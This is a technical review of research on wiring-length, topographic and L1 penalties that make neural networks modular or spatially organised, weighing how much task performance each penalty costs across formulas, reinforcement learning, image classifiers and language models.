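Liu and colleagues also changed λ during training. For the formulas, it was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. The weak penalty at the start gives the network time to learn the task before the stronger penalty removes connections, and the weak penalty at the end presumably lets the surviving weights recover. For images of digits, λ rose in four stages from 0.001 to 0.3, so training ended under the strongest penalty.

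### When a loss is modest

Liu and colleagues describe the method's effect on performance as none or modest. They compared networks trained with and without it on eight tasks:

| Task | Measure | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared terms | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with nested steps | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
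| Linear regression by a small transformer | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Points in two crescents | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The three perfect accuracy scores don't rule out a loss in performance, because a network's cross-entropy can rise considerably while its most probable answer stays correct. On MNIST, the error rate rose by a third, from 1.5% to 2.0%.

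The loss rose about eightfold for the formula with shared terms and elevenfold for the one with nested steps. Both losses started very small and remained small relative to the variance of the correct outputs. The nested formula is the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)², and its variance is about 0.25 when each input is drawn at random between −1 and 1. The ordinary network left about 0.05% of that variance unexplained and the penalised one about 0.5%. For the formula with shared terms, the unexplained share rose from about 0.006% to 0.05%.

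A fit that explains 99.5% of the variance is good enough for Liu and colleagues' purpose, which was to find the structure of an unknown formula by looking at the network. The added error would matter to someone who needed accurate predictions, since an elevenfold rise in squared error makes the typical error 3.3 times as large. The drop in performance would look even larger on the compute measure. If, for example, the ordinary network's loss fell in proportion to the inverse square root of training compute, that network could have matched the penalised network's loss with less than a hundredth of the compute.

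The formulas also rank differently by ratio than by difference. The loss for the formula with independent parts rose by only 28%, but this increase of 0.0016 was more than 20 times the increase for the formula with shared terms.

Each task has only one reported result with the method and one without, so we can't draw a trade-off frontier or judge how much the results vary between runs. They may vary a good deal, since in the modular addition task, random changes of about one part in a million to the initial weights visibly altered the final network.

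### Independent parts and shared terms

The formula with independent parts has two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. Neither needs the other's inputs, and the trained network split into two unconnected halves. Two separate halves can represent both outputs perfectly well, so the separation itself need not have raised the loss. The 28% rise must have another cause, such as the penalty on weights within each half or a failure of training to find the best separated solution.

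For the formula with shared terms, the outputs are x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². A network with one module per output would have to compute six squares, but a network that shares them needs only three. The penalised network had only three active units in its second hidden layer, one for each square, and each output used the squares in its formula. Duplicating the squares would have required more connections and increased the wiring penalty.

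Penalties on connections between preset groups apply to any signal that crosses a boundary, even if the alternative is to compute it twice. A wiring-length penalty also applies to the connections the second copy needs, so it can preserve cross-task transfer. However, it does not guarantee that each task will have its own module, and deleting the unit for x₁² would damage all three outputs.

Liu and colleagues found a similar result for another pair of outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. The network formed two parallel modules, which fits the two products that both outputs need. Its test loss was slightly higher than that of an ordinary network but lower than that of a network trained with a plain L1 penalty.

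The network trained to add numbers modulo 59 had three modules, wired as separate parallel branches, but it needed all of them for its single task. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters who correct one another's errors.

### Twenty tasks on a sheet, and more on a line

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden units' outputs back into those units at the next time step, so it can hold information in memory. They arranged 400 hidden units in a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so a good solution would reuse units across several tasks.

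The penalty combined an L1 norm on all the weights with an extra term, proportional to distance, on connections between hidden units. In a network trained with λ = 0.00001, only about 100 of the 400 units remained important. Units that were active in the same tasks tended to be neighbours, and most of the strong connections were short. A smaller group of fairly strong connections spanned longer distances, probably between modules, so the separation was far from complete.

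In this experiment, Liu and colleagues traced frontiers by plotting error against the number of active units, and again against the total length of all connections with weights above 0.01 in absolute value. On both plots, networks with the distance penalty did better than those with a plain L1 penalty. The two penalties had similar frontiers when the hidden units lay on a line instead of a sheet. The frontiers were also similar on a harder set of 84 tasks, but the hidden units in that network also lay on a line, so the advantage may have disappeared because of the line rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

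Arranging units on a line is a much tighter constraint than arranging them on a sheet. A unit in the middle of a sheet has 24 others within three steps, counting along rows and columns, while a unit in the middle of a line has six. A cluster of a few dozen units can therefore be compact on a sheet, but on a line most of its members must be far apart.

Plotting performance against the number of active units is a better test of locality's effect beyond sparsity than plotting it against wiring length. The distance penalty reduces wiring length, while L1 doesn't constrain where units are. Moving an L1 network's units after training could therefore shorten its wiring without changing its outputs. The number of active units doesn't depend on their positions. By that measure, adding locality to sparsity did not reduce performance on the line and improved it on the sheet.

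However, a network can solve the original 20 tasks with hidden units that connect only to themselves. Those connections have no length, so long connections may have been of little use for these tasks. The 84 harder tasks do require connections between units, so the tie with units arranged on a line is more informative than the win with units arranged on a sheet.

Liu and colleagues grouped units by how strongly their activity varied in each task, and found that these groups were more compact in space than in 10,000 random rearrangements of the same network. Networks with a plain L1 penalty showed no such pattern. These comparisons are good evidence that similar units were near one another, but only ablation could show whether the tasks depended on separate groups.

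### Locality at a fixed number of connections

If a penalty both removes and shortens connections, it is hard to tell which change affects performance. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of connections constant. They placed 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible connections between them. During training, the network repeatedly dropped some connections and grew the same number of new ones. One version also penalized long connections and made new connections more likely to be short.

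Test accuracy was higher with the wiring cost than without it, on data that included hand gestures, digits and human movements. For the movement data, Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.01. As λ increased, accuracy could rise at first, then levelled off and finally fell. Modularity also rose, peaked in about the same range and then declined. In part of the range of λ, the networks were both more modular and at least as accurate as those without the penalty. This is some of the best evidence that a degree of separation need not reduce accuracy, though the gain is in held-out accuracy and may reflect less memorisation.

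The separation was again only partial. A clustering algorithm found four modules in one of these networks, but for three of them, removing that module alone nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise walking.

Short connections can lower accuracy even when the total amount of wiring stays the same. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares models based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system with randomly rewired versions. Rewired models with the same total wiring but a different mix of lengths were more accurate than the model with the fly's own wiring. Longer connections let activity reach more neurons in fewer steps. Rewired models that also kept the fly's mix of lengths did slightly worse than the model with the fly's own wiring.

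These results probably differ because of how far information has to travel. Long connections are valuable if the signals needed for a decision start far apart and the network has only a few steps to combine them. If each part of the task needs only nearby signals, removing the long connections does little harm.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain L1 penalty with one weighted by distance, in networks of 128 spiking units, which communicate by brief pulses, on a task of recognising spoken digits. Distance was useful as well as penalised, because pulses took longer to reach distant units and the network could use the delays. Accuracy fell as the penalties became stronger. Modularity kept rising with the distance-weighted penalty but peaked before the strongest setting with the plain one. At the strongest setting, the networks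 with the plain penalty had stopped relying on recurrent connections altogether, so they had no useful recurrent structure left to divide into modules.

Network width has received less attention. Aslan and Nitschke (2025), in *Paying the Price for Reach*, trained recurrent networks of 50, 100 and 200 units to decide which foods were safe in which season. Their penalty multiplied each weight by the length of its connection and by a measure of how easily signals could pass between the two connected units through the whole network. Penalty strengths (λ) between about 0.05 and 0.10 made the networks more modular without harming performance. At higher values, accuracy fell most sharply in the largest networks.

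The same λ puts more pressure on wider networks, so this result doesn't establish that modularity reduces their accuracy more. The penalty is a sum over all recurrent connections, and the smallest network has 2,500 of them while the largest has 40,000. Individual weights tend to be smaller in a wider network, but not by enough to cancel the difference, and some of the distances are longer. A fair test would compare accuracy at equal measured modularity. The amount of training data was the same for every width, so the experiment can't show whether more data would have reduced the accuracy loss.

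### Smaller circuits in a digit classifier

Penalizing distance also made circuits easier to find in a later test. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained five networks on MNIST. One had no penalty, one had a plain L1 penalty, and the other three added the distance penalty, the swaps or both. An automatic search then looked for the units that mattered most for telling an 8 from a 3.

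The circuit from the full method contained about 1.4% of the possible connections, compared with 4.5% for plain L1 and 13.7% for the ordinary network. It correctly classified 97.0% of the images of those two digits, and the L1 circuit 96.1%. Most of the reduction came from the distance penalty, since the circuit was nearly as small without swaps (1.8%). Swapping increased the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower.

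These accuracies are for the circuits, not the whole networks. The comparison shows that the distance penalty can give smaller circuits than plain L1. Because Nainani used one set of penalty settings, it does not show how much accuracy the network would lose as the penalty grew.

### Reinforcement learning

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found a clearer loss of performance in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and controlled an agent in a small grid. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct key out of two. In another, it had to reach a goal without hitting three moving obstacles, and a third task used a three-dimensional grid with the obstacles. The agent earned 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its average return was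 its success rate.

One study used position swaps and a penalty based on the logarithm of each weighted length. An L1 norm penalizes two weights of 0.5 as much as one weight of 1, whereas a logarithmic penalty is larger for the two small weights, so it favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. The logarithmic penalty gave a better trade-off between return and separation than L1.

After the penalised phase, Soligo and colleagues deleted every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, then ran a recovery phase that trained the remaining weights with no penalty. The performance losses that remained therefore reflect what the network could no longer do, or failed to relearn, with the connections it had left. They are unlikely to come from the direct shrinking of useful weights.

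The first three rows below give average changes at the point where modules emerged, compared with training without the penalty. The other rows give the success rates of individual networks.

| Task | λ | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | about 0.02 | return down 0.8% |
| Obstacles, flat grid | about 0.02 | return down 11.4% |
| Obstacles, three dimensions | about 0.04 | return down 12.5% |
| Keys | 0.02 | success rate 0.99 |
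| Keys | 0.12 | success rate 0.94 |
| Obstacles, three dimensions | 0.06 | success rate 0.77 |

Soligo and colleagues measured structural separation by isolation, the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside it. Fairly weak penalties produced most of this separation. Averaged over the three tasks, isolation rose from 0.78 at λ = 0.01 to 0.92 at λ = 0.05, but tripling the penalty to λ = 0.15 raised it only to 0.95.

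The modules divided the work by direction of movement. One controlled up and down, another left and right, and in three dimensions a third controlled forward and backward. This division suits the search for a key because the agent can close the vertical and horizontal distances one at a time. Both modules need the input that identifies the correct key, and the networks continued to share it even under strong penalties. Isolation in this task reached only 0.82.

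Avoiding an obstacle is harder to divide between modules. An obstacle one row above the agent blocks its way up only if it is also in the same column, so the module for vertical movement needs horizontal information. In both obstacle tasks, the modules became fully independent at high λ, and the networks relied increasingly on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. The penalty removed connections that carried information needed by more than one module, which probably explains much of the difference in performance loss between the tasks.

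Soligo and colleagues also tested what distance contributed beyond sparsity. At a given return, penalizing distance and making the swaps both increased isolation, but these effects shrank as the penalty grew. When very few connections are left, the paths through a network tend to be separate regardless of where its units are. But penalizing distance also brought the modules found from the weights into closer agreement with groups of units that were active together, and this effect grew with the penalty.

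In Pong, a simpler game, the penalty did not visibly reduce performance. All the networks trained at λ = 0.045 achieved the perfect score of 21, and a network with 37 parameters could match one with 435. But the paddle moves along only one axis, and the network formed a single module, so the penalty made the network sparser without separating tasks.

Ablation confirmed that the modules in the grid tasks mostly did separate work. Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50. In the key network trained at λ = 0.12, disabling the vertical module reduced vertical moves from 51% of all moves to 2%, and disabling the horizontal module reduced horizontal moves from 49% to 3%. In the network trained at λ = 0.02, disabling the vertical module had nearly as strong an effect, but disabling the horizontal module still left horizontal moves at 28%. The λ = 0.12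 network divided the work more cleanly but had a success rate of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the λ = 0.02 network. Some of that difference may be chance, because there was only one network at each penalty strength.

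## Penalties that make neighbouring units alike

The other kind of locality penalty is based on differences between neighbouring units rather than the length of connections. Researchers give each unit a place on a two-dimensional sheet and add a loss term that falls as neighbouring units become more alike. Neuroscientists call this topographic training, after the maps in the cortex, where nearby cells tend to respond to similar things. Most of these networks are models of the brain, but researchers also measure their task performance, since a network that can barely recognise objects is of little use for studying vision.

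### A layer and its blurred copy

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, based their penalty on the weights. They arrange the units of a layer in a rectangle that is as nearly square as possible. Each input to the layer has one weight to every unit, so the weights from one input form a picture on the sheet, with one pixel per unit. (In a convolutional network, each pixel belongs to one filter.) They blur each picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. The penalty, TopoLoss, compares each picture C_i with its blurred copy C_i′:

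TopoLoss = −(1/N) × Σ (C_i · C_i′) / (‖C_i‖ ‖C_i′‖)

total loss = task loss + τ × TopoLoss

N is the number of pictures, and τ is the penalty strength, called λ elsewhere. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pictures differ only in scale and 0 when they are unrelated.

If blurring replaced each block of 3 × 3 units with its average, a picture of independent random weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.33 to its blurred copy, and a picture with equal weights inside each block would have a similarity of 1. At τ = 50, a gain of 0.01 in average similarity offsets a rise of 0.5 in task loss. That is a heavy penalty, because a network guessing at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of only 6.9.

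To score smoothness, Deb and colleagues correlate the activity of pairs of units over many inputs and plot the correlations against the distance between them on the sheet. The score is the highest correlation on this curve minus the lowest, so it is large when nearby units are alike and distant ones are not.

Sorting the units of an ordinary trained network so that similar ones lie side by side creates some smoothness without changing the network's outputs. TopoLoss instead keeps the units' positions fixed and changes the weights, which can reduce accuracy.

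### The frontier on ImageNet

Deb and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, both without the penalty and at τ = 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The network trained at τ = 50 was the least accurate, 25% below the unpenalised network. The accuracy of LLCNN-G, an earlier topographic model that blends the outputs of neighbouring filters, had dropped by 41%.

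These are probably relative percentages. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 70% of the test photographs correctly. A drop of 41 percentage points would leave LLCNN-G at about 29%, but the paper's chart includes that model and its accuracy axis is labelled from 45% to 75%. A relative drop of 41% would leave it at about 41%, which is much closer to that range. If the percentages are relative, the network at τ = 50 classified about 53% of the photographs correctly, so its error rate rose from roughly 30% to 47%.

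The comparison with another earlier method, the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), is more closely matched. TDANNs apply their spatial term at eight places in the network, so the researchers trained an extra ResNet-18 with TopoLoss at eight similar places. Its accuracy fell by 3%, compared with 6% for the TDANN (5% according to an appendix). It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative percentages, which matters because the baselines differed. The TDANN had learned its features without labels, which usually gives a lower starting accuracy, so a drop of a given number of points would be a larger share of it. Matching the places also doesn't guarantee that the two networks were equally smooth.

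Accuracy dropped by 7% instead of 3% when TopoLoss was applied to all 19 of the convolutional layers it normally covers. The drop grew roughly in proportion to the number of penalised layers, which fits the idea that unconstrained layers can compensate for much of what is lost by constraining others.

The accuracy probably falls because the units become redundant. Deb and colleagues found that effective dimensionality fell as smoothness rose, in both image and language models. This measure equals k when a layer's activity varies equally in k independent directions and not at all in others. A layer of near-copies passes fewer distinct features to the next layer, as a narrower layer would. Smoother language models also lost less performance when the researchers replaced a penalised layer's weights with a coarser version of the same sheet, as expected if neighbouring units compute similar features.

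### Larger networks

If smoothness uses up capacity, a bigger network should be able to reach the same accuracy with more smoothness. ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18 and was more accurate at similar levels of smoothness. At τ = 1, it roughly matched the accuracy of the unpenalised ResNet-18 while being about as smooth as the earlier topographic models.

This raises the accuracy achievable at a given smoothness, but it doesn't show that a large network loses less accuracy when made smooth. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% on ImageNet, so the penalised one lost around six points, nearly all of its advantage over ResNet-18. ResNet-50 is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate width. The same τ also doesn't produce the same smoothness in both networks, since ResNet-18 needed τ = 10 to come closest to the TDANN's score.

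### Language models

Deb and colleagues also trained language models with about 125 million parameters, applying TopoLoss only to the first feed-forward matrix in each layer. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Models trained on Wikipedia scored about as well with the penalty as without it. Models trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages came close to their baseline, with small drops as τ increased. Those drops did not seem to grow as the training data increased from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. This is one of the few direct measurements of how the reduction in performance depends on the amount of training data, though a grammar test may miss much of that reduction. At higher settings of τ, the Wikipedia models became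 worse at predicting the next token in ordinary web text, as measured by perplexity.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, reported the loss itself. They trained a model similar to GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens and placed the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward part on a 28 × 28 grid. Their penalty for one such part is

½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists the correlations in activity between pairs of units, d lists the inverse distances between the same pairs, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The penalty is zero when similarity falls off with distance exactly as d does. Its strength was 2.5, which the researchers chose because weaker settings produced too little spatial order and stronger ones harmed performance.

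The validation loss was 3.075 with the penalty and 2.966 without. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was therefore about 11.5% higher with the penalty (21.6 rather than 19.4), and the topographic model gave the correct next token a probability about 10% lower on average (in the geometric mean). The difference looks larger in terms of compute. If loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.05, for example, the ordinary model could have matched the topographic one with about half the compute.

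BLiMP accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned both models, rose from 65% to 68%. Rathi and colleagues conclude that spatial order came at "virtually no cost to performance", which is hard to reconcile with the validation loss. They also compared only one model of each kind, so some of each difference may be due to chance.

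The larger BLiMP drop in TopoLM may have to do with where the penalty applies. Rathi and colleagues constrained the output of every attention and feed-forward part, whereas TopoLoss constrained half of the feed-forward matrices and none of the attention parts.

### When a weak penalty helps

Rathi and colleagues suggest that the GLUE score rose because the spatial term discouraged overfitting. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, tested two such penalties in small image classifiers. They arranged the units of the last hidden layer in an 11 × 11 grid. One penalty penalised the distance between the incoming weights of adjacent units, and the other penalised a lack of correlation between their activity. For each penalty, they trained ten networks at each of six strengths from λ = 0.1 to 3.

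On MNIST digits, where the unpenalised networks scored about 97%, the weakest weight penalty raised accuracy slightly and strong penalties lowered it by up to two percentage points. The published version, *Beyond topography* (Truong and Hasson, 2026), reports gains of 0.7 standard deviations for the weight penalty at λ = 0.1 and between 0.9 and 1.5 for the activity penalty at λ = 0.1 to 0.5. With ten networks per setting, a gain of 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but a gain of 1.5 is much less likely to be. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy in the 2025 version was 78% without a penalty, 77–78% with the activity penalty and 74–77% with the weight penalty, so even the weakest weight penalty did not help.

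The proof that a penalty can't improve a perfectly trained network concerns training loss only, and a simple calculation shows how held-out performance can improve. Suppose that two neighbouring units have ideal weights a and b from the same input, and that a limited training set gives each learned weight an independent random error with variance σ². The penalty pulls both weights a fraction s of the way towards their average. The expected squared error of each weight is then

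σ²/2 + (1 − s)²σ²/2 + s²(a − b)²/4

For small s, the middle term falls in proportion to s, while the last term rises only with s². A weak enough pull therefore always reduces the expected error. A strong pull increases it if the ideal weights are far apart.

For example, if a and b differ by 2 and σ² is 1, the error is 1 with no pull, 0.83 with s = 1/3 and 1.5 with s = 1. Ten times as much data might reduce σ² to 0.1. The error would then be 0.1 with no pull and 0.18 with s = 1/3. A penalty that reduces error when data are scarce can therefore increase it when there is more data.

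This explanation fits Truong and Hasson's results poorly. If it were right, the penalty should help most where networks overfit most. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached about 96% accuracy on training images and only 78% on test images, but the penalty mostly lowered their accuracy. The MNIST networks reached about 97% on both, so there was little overfitting to reduce. Another possible explanation is dropout, which switches off random units during training. The MNIST networks dropped half the units of the penalised layer at each step, so having a similar neighbour still on may have helped when a unit was switched off. Truong and Hasson point instead to effective dimensionality, which was higher for the activity of weakly penalised networks than for that of unpenalised ones.

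### Why studies disagree

Truong and Hasson list earlier topographic models whose performance fell and others whose performance held steady or rose. TopoLM is on both lists because its BLiMP score fell and its GLUE score rose. TopoNets are on the second list, although the ResNet-18 at τ = 50 lost a quarter of its accuracy. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of which penalty strength and which test to report.

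The weight penalty could also appear to harm or help the same network, depending on whether the test included noise. It lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but reduced the damage from random noise that Truong and Hasson added to the final layer's weights.

Studies also differ in how much of the network they penalise. In *Beyond topography*, Truong and Hasson fine-tuned a larger pretrained network on 100 ImageNet classes, applying the penalty only to a new layer of 256 units. Accuracy stayed about the same. The rest of the network was free to adapt, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen if the penalty applied to every layer.

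### Alike is not separate

None of these penalties requires modules. If every unit in a layer had identical incoming weights, each picture would match its blurred copy and TopoLoss would reach its minimum, but all the units would depend on the inputs in the same way, so the layer would have no separate modules. Conversely, two groups of units with no connections between them would have a high TopoLoss if the weights within each group varied randomly from one unit to the next.

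In the networks that Truong and Hasson trained with the strongest activity penalty, so many of the 121 units were highly correlated with one another that the grid came close to being a single group.

Neighbouring units can also be alike and still be shared between tasks. In one of Deb and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, the map of units that preferred faces closely resembled the map for bodies (similarity 0.79) but differed from the map for scenes (−0.41). These maps record only activity, so they can't replace ablation.

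In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) switched off half the units in regions where all units preferred similar features. The network kept 91% of its accuracy, presumably because neighbouring units were largely redundant. They measured overall accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether any region served only one class.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that different units do different work. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that handles images, sound and text, with a smoothness penalty on one sheet that covers all its layers. When they suppressed the 10% of units in its vision part that were most selective for faces, the model lost almost all ability to identify faces but could still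 recognise most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact.

This separation came with no measurable loss of performance. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, the model scored 43.78%, compared with 43.70% for a version fine-tuned without the spatial term and 43.35% for the original. But the fine-tuning used only about 4,500 videos and trained the model to reproduce the original's outputs, so it started from a good solution and strongly favoured keeping it. The researchers also inserted a trainable matrix after each layer to map its activity onto the sheet, which can produce a smooth map while leaving much of the underlying computation unchanged.

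The ablation doesn't show that smoothness caused the separation, either. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units to suppress based on how they responded to faces, and they note that similar ablations are possible in models with no spatial layout. The original model may already have had units needed only for face recognition, in which case the penalty only gathered them in one place.

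## An L1 penalty on a network that learns five rules

The wiring-length experiments used a plain L1 penalty mainly as a baseline. This penalty doesn't require preset groups or positions in space. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian asked whether it can divide a network between tasks by itself.

Their network received two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 127, as seven binary digits (bits) each. It had to return the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It had three hidden layers of 300 units, with seven outputs for each rule, and learned all five rules at once. The training objective was

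total loss = average squared error over the rules + λ × (sum, over the four weight matrices, of the average |weight|)

Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of several penalty strengths l from 0 to 15, where l is five times λ. The penalty is already heavy at l = 5, where reducing the average weight by 0.01 in all four matrices offsets a rise of 0.04 in squared error. For comparison, a network that answered 0.5 for every bit would have a squared error of 0.25.

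### Scoring weights by silencing them

To find out which weights a rule depends on, Shi and colleagues set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero on its own and measure the mean squared change in the rule's seven outputs. They divide each result by the rule's mean squared output so that rules with larger outputs don't dominate. For each rule, they then select the top quarter of the weights in each matrix by this measure, leaving out any with practically no effect. To extract the part of the network that serves one rule, they keep its selected weights, set all the others to zero and leave the biases unchanged.

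The modularity score M measures how far each weight's effect is concentrated on one rule. Let p_r be rule r's share of a weight's total score, counting only the rules for which the weight is in the top quarter. The concentration of that weight is

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The value of z is 1 for a weight that affects a single rule, 0.375 for one that affects two rules equally, and 0 for one that affects all five equally. M is the average of z over a matrix, with each weight counted in proportion to its total score.

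The cutoff makes low and middling values of M harder to interpret. If each rule's top quarter were a random selection of weights with equal scores, M would be about 0.51, because many weights would be in only one rule's top quarter by chance. Under a strong penalty, most weights have almost no effect, so the cutoff excludes few that matter and M mostly reflects the scores.

### Separation near the outputs

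Shi and colleagues tracked M during training in the three matrices that lead into the hidden layers, using a faster, gradient-based estimate of the scores. Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.278 in the first matrix, 0.375 in the second and 0.277 in the third. At l = 1, it was 0.440 in the second and 0.481 in the third. At l = 5, it reached 0.883 in the third, which is about the value for a weight with 95% of its effect on one rule and 5% on another. Doubling the penalty strength to l = 10 did not raise it further (0.874). The second matrix levelled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed weakly specialised.

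M in the third matrix measures how far each unit in the last hidden layer serves a single rule. A weight leading into one of these units can affect a rule only through the unit's connections to that rule's outputs. If the outputs are plain weighted sums, all the weights into one unit therefore divide their effects between the rules in the same proportions, apart from the cutoff. M doesn't measure where the units get their information, so the network as a whole may be less modular than the high score suggests, since units that serve different rules can receive the same signals from the layer before.

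Shi and colleagues explain the sharing in early layers with a result about L1 penalties in linear models. Such a penalty reliably selects the features a task needs only if the other features are not too closely correlated with them. Suppose the correct answer is u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated features of equal size, and a third feature, v, has a correlation of ρ with each. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of u₁ and u₂ from 1 to 1 − λ, which leaves λ(u₁ + u₂) unexplained. The correlation of v with this remainder is 2ρλ, and v stays out of the solution only if 2ρλ is at most λ. When ρ is above ½, v enters the solution because a weight on it adds less to the penalty than the weights on u₁ and u₂ that it replaces.

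Features in the early layers all come from the same 14 input bits, so they probably overlap a lot, while later layers can produce features that are easier to tell apart. The proof applies to a linear approximation of the network, and the paper offers it only as a possible interpretation of the depth pattern.

The rules also overlap, which is a simpler reason to share features. Four of the five use a, and a(a + b) is the sum of a² and ab. Like the wiring-length penalty, an L1 penalty increases with every duplicate of a shared feature. Averaging within each matrix strengthens this effect. The first matrix has 4,200 weights and the next two have 90,000 each, so a weight in the first adds about 21 times as much to the penalty as one of the same size in the others.

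Raising λ is unlikely to produce complete separation, because it removes connections that no rule needs but also increases the penalty for duplication. The depth at which networks separate probably also depends on the task. Qian and colleagues found that their activity-based penalty led a deep network to disentangle mixed inputs at a depth that suited the task.

### Exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2

The L1 penalty is the γ = 1 case of a family of penalties on |weight|^γ. Shi and colleagues compared it with γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 at l = 5. With γ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the extracted parts were small and preserved their own rule, and the deeper matrices were strongly specialised. With γ = 2, the parts were much larger and preserved their rule less well, and M in the deeper matrices was lower.

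The difference comes from how strongly each penalty shrinks small weights. At a weight of 0.01, the slope of the penalty is 0.02 when γ is 2, 1 when γ is 1, and 5 when γ is 0.5. The squared penalty therefore barely shrinks weights that are already small, and it leaves many weak connections in place. The other two keep shrinking small weights until they are practically zero.

However, the two penalties can differ in strength at the same l. For a weight of 0.01, the squared penalty is a hundredth of the L1 penalty, so some of the contrast may come from the penalty being weaker rather than from its being a different kind. A fairer comparison would match the networks on accuracy.

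An older experiment found much less difference between L1 and the squared penalty. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small digit classifiers with various penalties and measured how clearly their hidden units fell into groups with similar functions. L1 had a surprisingly weak effect, similar to that of the squared penalty, perhaps because both left similar shares of the weights near zero. Dropout had the largest effect, but it worked by making units near-copies of one another. These networks learned only one task, so they had no distinct rules for the penalty to separate.

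### The missing accuracies

Shi and colleagues measure how well an extracted part works by its relative accuracy, the share of bits it gets right divided by the share its full network gets right. This ratio can't show how much the penalty lowers the full network's accuracy. A part that gets 80% of the bits right has a relative accuracy of 0.80 if the full network is perfect, and 1.00 if the penalty has reduced the full network's accuracy to 80% as well.

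Relative accuracy can also stay well above zero when a part of the network has lost the rule entirely. For a(a + b), always answering 0 gets about 57% of the bits right, because the product of two random numbers is even three times out of four and the next few bits are also 0 more often than 1. If the full network gets 80% right, a part that always answers 0 has a relative accuracy of about 0.71.

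Shi and colleagues do not report the full networks' absolute accuracies at each penalty strength, even in the supplement. The closest figure they give is the lowest accuracy on a(a + b) among 120 networks trained at four strengths, including zero. It was 78.2% of bits, and they do not say at which strength it occurred. This rules out a collapse on that rule, but the penalty could have caused anything from no loss to a loss of about 20 percentage points. If errors fell on the seven bits independently, a network at 78.2% would get only 18% of whole answers right.

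Indirect evidence suggests that the penalised networks were far from perfectly accurate. Shi and colleagues computed a(a + b) by feeding the output of the extracted addition part into the extracted multiplication part, without retraining either. At l = 5 and l = 10, this chain matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the rule, and it could do better only if the full network made mistakes.

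The networks' activity also became simpler. The effective number of directions over which its variance was spread fell from about 27 at l = 0 to about 10 at l = 15 (calculated as the exponential of the reported median entropy). This could mean that the networks found a more efficient solution, or that they stopped computing some of the bits.

A side benchmark gives absolute accuracies for three networks trained on all five rules and 15 trained on one rule each, all at λ = 1. The joint networks averaged 76.4% and the single-rule networks 86.8%, while constant answers would get about 60%. The ten-point gap isn't clear evidence of interference between the rules, because five single-rule networks together had five times as many weights as one joint network. If the benchmark averaged the loss over rules, as the main experiment did, each rule's error also counted only a fifth as much against the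 penalty in the joint networks. The benchmark included no unpenalised networks, so it doesn't measure how much the penalty lowers accuracy.

The best sign of such a trade-off is an experiment in which Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss on one rule by five. They used λ = 5, five times the value behind l = 5 in the main sweep. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) raised average accuracy on all five rules, and the extracted parts generally kept more weights. Plausibly, the penalty had been removing weights that several rules could use, and a larger loss on one rule made them worth keeping. If so, the strong penalty had suppressed transfer between tasks.

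Emphasising a² or b² raised accuracy on that rule and lowered it on the others, which looks more like interference. But emphasising addition lowered accuracy even on addition. The learning rate was 500 times that of the main sweep, so erratic training may account for some of these results.

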